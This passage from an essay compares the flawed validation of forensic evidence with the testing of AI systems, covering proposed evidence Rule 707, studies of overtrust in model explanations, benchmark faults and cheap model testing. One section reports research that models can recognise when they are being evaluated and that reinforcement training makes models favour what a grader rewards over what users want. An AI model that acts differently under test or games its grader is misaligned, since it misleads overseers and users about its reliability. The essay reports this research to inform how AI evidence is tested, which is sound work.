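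The federal committee that drafts evidence rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The public comment period ended in February 2026, and the committee then rewrote the draft. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the new text. It applies when a party offers the output of an AI system without an expert and Rule 702 would have covered the same conclusion from a human witness. That party would have to:

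- show that the output meets the requirements of Rule 702, including reliable methods reliably applied to the facts
- ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances
- give the other side reasonable notice.

Under the committee's draft note, judges would ask for much of the evidence that courts failed to ask of forensic dentists. They should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether its training data represent the people involved, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its answer, the judge should usually exclude it. But an expert could overcome this by describing how the system was trained and showing, for example through validation studies, that its error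 rate is low.

The last point is sensible, because a low measured error rate is more informative to a court than an explanation. The rest of the draft relies more heavily on explanations. An engineer could give a judge a clear and accurate account of how a face-recognition program works without knowing how often it picks the wrong face. The dentists in *Marx* gave that kind of explanation. The note would encourage a judge to ask for the error rate, but the text of the rule would not require it.

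Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. At its May 2026 meeting, the committee chose to consult technology experts before deciding whether to publish the revised draft. That month, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away. The American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider effort to write rules for AI.

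Lawyers disagree about whether parties are already offering AI evidence without an expert. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness reported searching the case law and finding no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without one. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already doing this with AI evidence, especially in criminal cases. Both accounts could be right, because the witness searched only for generative AI and many trial rulings never appear in published case law.

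Bellin would use the hearsay rule instead. Witnesses generally cannot repeat what another person told them outside court, and he would extend that bar to what an AI system told them, with exceptions for evidence that deserves admission. The committee thinks the existing hearsay rule probably does not apply, because its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination. Bellin's proposal would keep the officer's ChatGPT story out of most trials. Courts would still depend on Rule 702 for systems that an expert presents.

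### What makes people believe an AI answer

Outside court, no judge screens an AI system's answers before people rely on them. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

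These explanations left out useful information that the model had about its own uncertainty. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these can show when it is likely to be wrong. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of the explanations to reflect these probabilities, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

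Explanations seem to make people rely more on an AI's answers, whether those answers are right or wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports this effect in an experiment with 308 people. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, both of which a user can check without expert knowledge. Jurors in the mock trials by Gittings and colleagues likewise responded to explanations they could not check.

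An AI system can help its users by expressing doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from an imaginary AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person doubt, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Such a warning is useful only if it accompanies the answers more likely to be wrong, because people would learn to ignore it if it came with every answer.

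Studies of medical advice show that people trust AI too much in some conditions and too little in others. Shekar and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, gave 300 people answers to medical questions. Doctors on a health website had written some of the answers. A language model had written the rest, and physicians had sorted those by accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell the model's answers from the doctors'. They rated even the model's inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors', and many said they would follow the bad advice.

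*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis et al., 2024) found the opposite reaction. More than 2,000 people read the same medical advice, labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI system, or a doctor using AI. They rated it as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI, and were less willing to follow it.

These two findings are compatible because people may like how a model writes and still distrust the idea of a machine giving medical advice. Neither reaction depends on whether the advice is correct, so a warning label could make people reject good advice along with bad.

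### The argument from forensic science

Bite-mark and hair evidence supports an argument about AI that has three premises:

1. People who cannot check an answer have to judge it by other signs, such as the source's credentials, fluency and confidence.
2. These signs indicate accuracy only if something has connected them to it, such as regular correction of mistakes or a test showing that confident answers are right more often.
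3. A test establishes accuracy only for cases like those it included.

If these premises are true, then credentials, fluency and confidence are weak evidence that an answer is correct until somebody has measured the source's accuracy on similar cases.

The forensic record strongly supports the second premise. Forensic dentists had certificates, decades of practice and sincere confidence, but they did poorly when researchers tested them. Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues show that an AI system's explanations can increase trust without being more accurate. Their results also show how to restore the link between trust and accuracy, by matching a model's wording to probabilities that researchers have checked against its actual record.

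PCAST also holds the third premise. In its 2017 addendum, PCAST wrote that the problems tested in a study define "the specific bounds" within which that study has established a method's validity. A DNA program that works on mixtures of two people may fail on mixtures of five. Butler and colleagues agree, and consider it inappropriate to apply any overall statement about reliability to a particular case.

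There is good reason to read the third premise loosely, because no two cases are identical and skill often carries over to new problems. A model that has answered thousands of varied chemistry questions correctly will probably do well on the next one, even if it is new. This is why the conclusion calls the signs weak rather than worthless. But dentists' skill with living patients did not carry over to reading bite marks in bruises. Testers can find out whether two tasks are close enough by testing performance on both.

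An AI system's credentials are usually its test scores. These are better evidence than a forensic dentist's certificate because they are based on checking answers against a key rather than on colleagues' opinions. How much better depends on the quality of the test.

### Old faults in new tests

The tests that flattered forensic examiners had faults that also occur in tests of AI.

**Unrepresentative samples.** Researchers tested dentists on bite marks in pig skin, which differs from the skin of a murder victim. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) measured a similar gap for AI. Language models given written descriptions of ten medical situations named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. Nearly 1,300 members of the public then worked through the same situations, some with a model's help. Those who used a model named a relevant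 condition less than 35 percent of the time, no better than those who used whatever other sources they liked.

The models had the necessary medical knowledge, but people left out details when they described the problem or failed to pick the right suggestion from the reply. A test that gives the model a complete description cannot detect either failure. Newer models may respond with better questions, and another test with real users could show whether they do.

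A multiple-choice question works like a closed-set test because the right answer is always among the options, which isn't guaranteed when diagnosing a real patient. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi et al., 2025) replaced the correct option in 68 medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". Accuracy fell for all six models tested, by between about 9 and 38 percentage points. Some of the drop may come from the unusual wording, but it fits the pattern in firearms tests, where examiners made more mistakes once the right gun could be missing.

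Firearms examiners could protect their test scores by answering "inconclusive", but many AI tests count "I don't know" as wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that this rewards guessing. A model that is unsure about 30 four-option questions can expect to gain seven or eight points by guessing, instead of none by admitting doubt. The score is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust the model when it sounds certain.

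Perlin and colleagues list eight peer-reviewed studies that validate TrueAllele, and Perlin, who developed the program, is an author of seven of them. Other people therefore need to see the data, although the developer's involvement does not make the results wrong and the developer may well know best how to test the program. When forensic laboratories invited NIST's reviewers to inspect their DNA validation studies in private, the reviewers declined, explaining that the public would only have gone from trusting the laboratory to trusting NIST and still could not have checked the results.

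Some tests of forensic dentists used old convictions as the answer key, though convictions can be wrong. AI tests can have faulty answer keys too. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used AI test, contained errors. On such a test, a system that had memorized the faulty key could outscore one that answered every question correctly.

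Errors in the answer key matter more as systems improve. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got the right final answer on 49. Several of its answers were first marked wrong, until the researchers found that the errors were in the human solutions. They could settle those disagreements because a physicist can check a calculation line by line. Nobody could settle a disagreement between a model and a forensic dentist about a bruise that way.

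### Why AI systems are easier to test

Physicists could check the model's work, which cost less than $3 per problem. A large advantage of models over human examiners is that they are cheaper to test. A tester needs about 3,000 comparisons without an error to be 95 percent confident that a false positive rate is below 1 in 1,000. Testing human examiners on that scale means recruiting many busy people. A model could do 3,000 problems for $9,000 at $3 each, although somebody would still have to prepare the problems and make sure the answers were right.

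Testers can also ask a model the same question in different ways. They could give it two fingerprints, then give it the same pair with a note that the suspect has confessed, and count how often its answer changes. Dror and colleagues tried something similar with only five fingerprint examiners, who could not forget the case between attempts as a model can when it starts afresh each time.

A test of one copy of a model also applies to every identical copy. One human examiner's results can't be applied to others in this way because examiners differ too much, as the Ames firearms study found. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among three of them is little more evidence than one copy's answer. The same is true of dentists who merely follow a colleague. Test results can also go out of date when the developer changes the model.

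Some AI outputs can be checked without trusting the system that produced them. Lean is a computer language for writing mathematical proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Someone who cannot follow a proof written by an AI system can run the checker instead, while bite-mark analysis had no comparable check. A reader still has to make sure that the formal statement means what its author says it means, which takes some expertise but much less than finding or following the proof.

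### Why a good score can still mislead

Testers rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as in use. Forensic examiners usually knew when they were being tested, and AI systems can sometimes tell too. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Testers can therefore no longer assume that a model will act the same way in a test as in use, although recognizing a test does not prove that it will act differently.

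Training can also teach a model to aim for a high score. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that had not included safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then tested which it chose. Later versions more often chose what the grader favored.

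Training a model to please a grader is risky on questions that the grader cannot judge well. A grader who likes confident, detailed answers would train the model to produce them, whether or not they were right. Prosecutors may have selected expert witnesses in a similar way, by rehiring the dentists who persuaded juries.

Developers can make a test harder to recognize by mixing questions with known answers into ordinary use, as forensic laboratories can do with test samples, provided that nothing about the questions reveals that they are a test.

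Researchers can measure an error rate only when they can find out the right answers. They can make bites in pig skin with known teeth, mix DNA from known people, or wait to see whether a forecast comes true. But people may never agree on whether a new law did more good than harm, so researchers can't measure how often an AI system gets such questions right. The best evidence available is then the system's record on other questions, and users have to judge how closely those questions resemble theirs.

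### Whether the comparison is unfair to AI

Some readers will think the comparison with bite-mark analysis is misleading, because developers and researchers constantly test AI systems, often with excellent results.

Medical diagnosis is a strong example. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its AI system MAI-DxO, also described in Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The system and a group of general physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before naming a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, while the physicians, who could consult reference materials, were right 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80 percent of the time and the physicians 47 percent.

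This study avoids several faults of earlier tests. The system had to ask for information instead of receiving a complete description. The study also included ordinary cases as well as famous ones, and compared the system with the people a patient might otherwise consult. A hospital that ignored such results because dentists had once misled juries would be drawing the wrong lesson, and its patients could suffer. The experiment by Reis and colleagues suggests that some people would reject good advice merely because a machine gave it.

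The objection works against anyone who takes the forensic record as a reason to distrust AI in general. It does not refute the argument from the three premises, in which measured accuracy is the right reason to trust an expert. Jurors never had a measured accuracy figure for bite marks, but a doctor deciding whether to use MAI-DxO has one and can reasonably give it more weight than the system's fluency or its developer's reputation.

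An overall accuracy of 80 percent does not show how often the system wrongly diagnoses a healthy person with a serious disease. If a clinic used it to screen people with mild symptoms, and few of them were ill, most of its positive results could be false alarms. In the simulated cases, the system also got its answers from a written record, whereas a frightened patient may misremember when the pain began. Bean and colleagues found that a model's success with written cases did not carry over to members of the public who used it.
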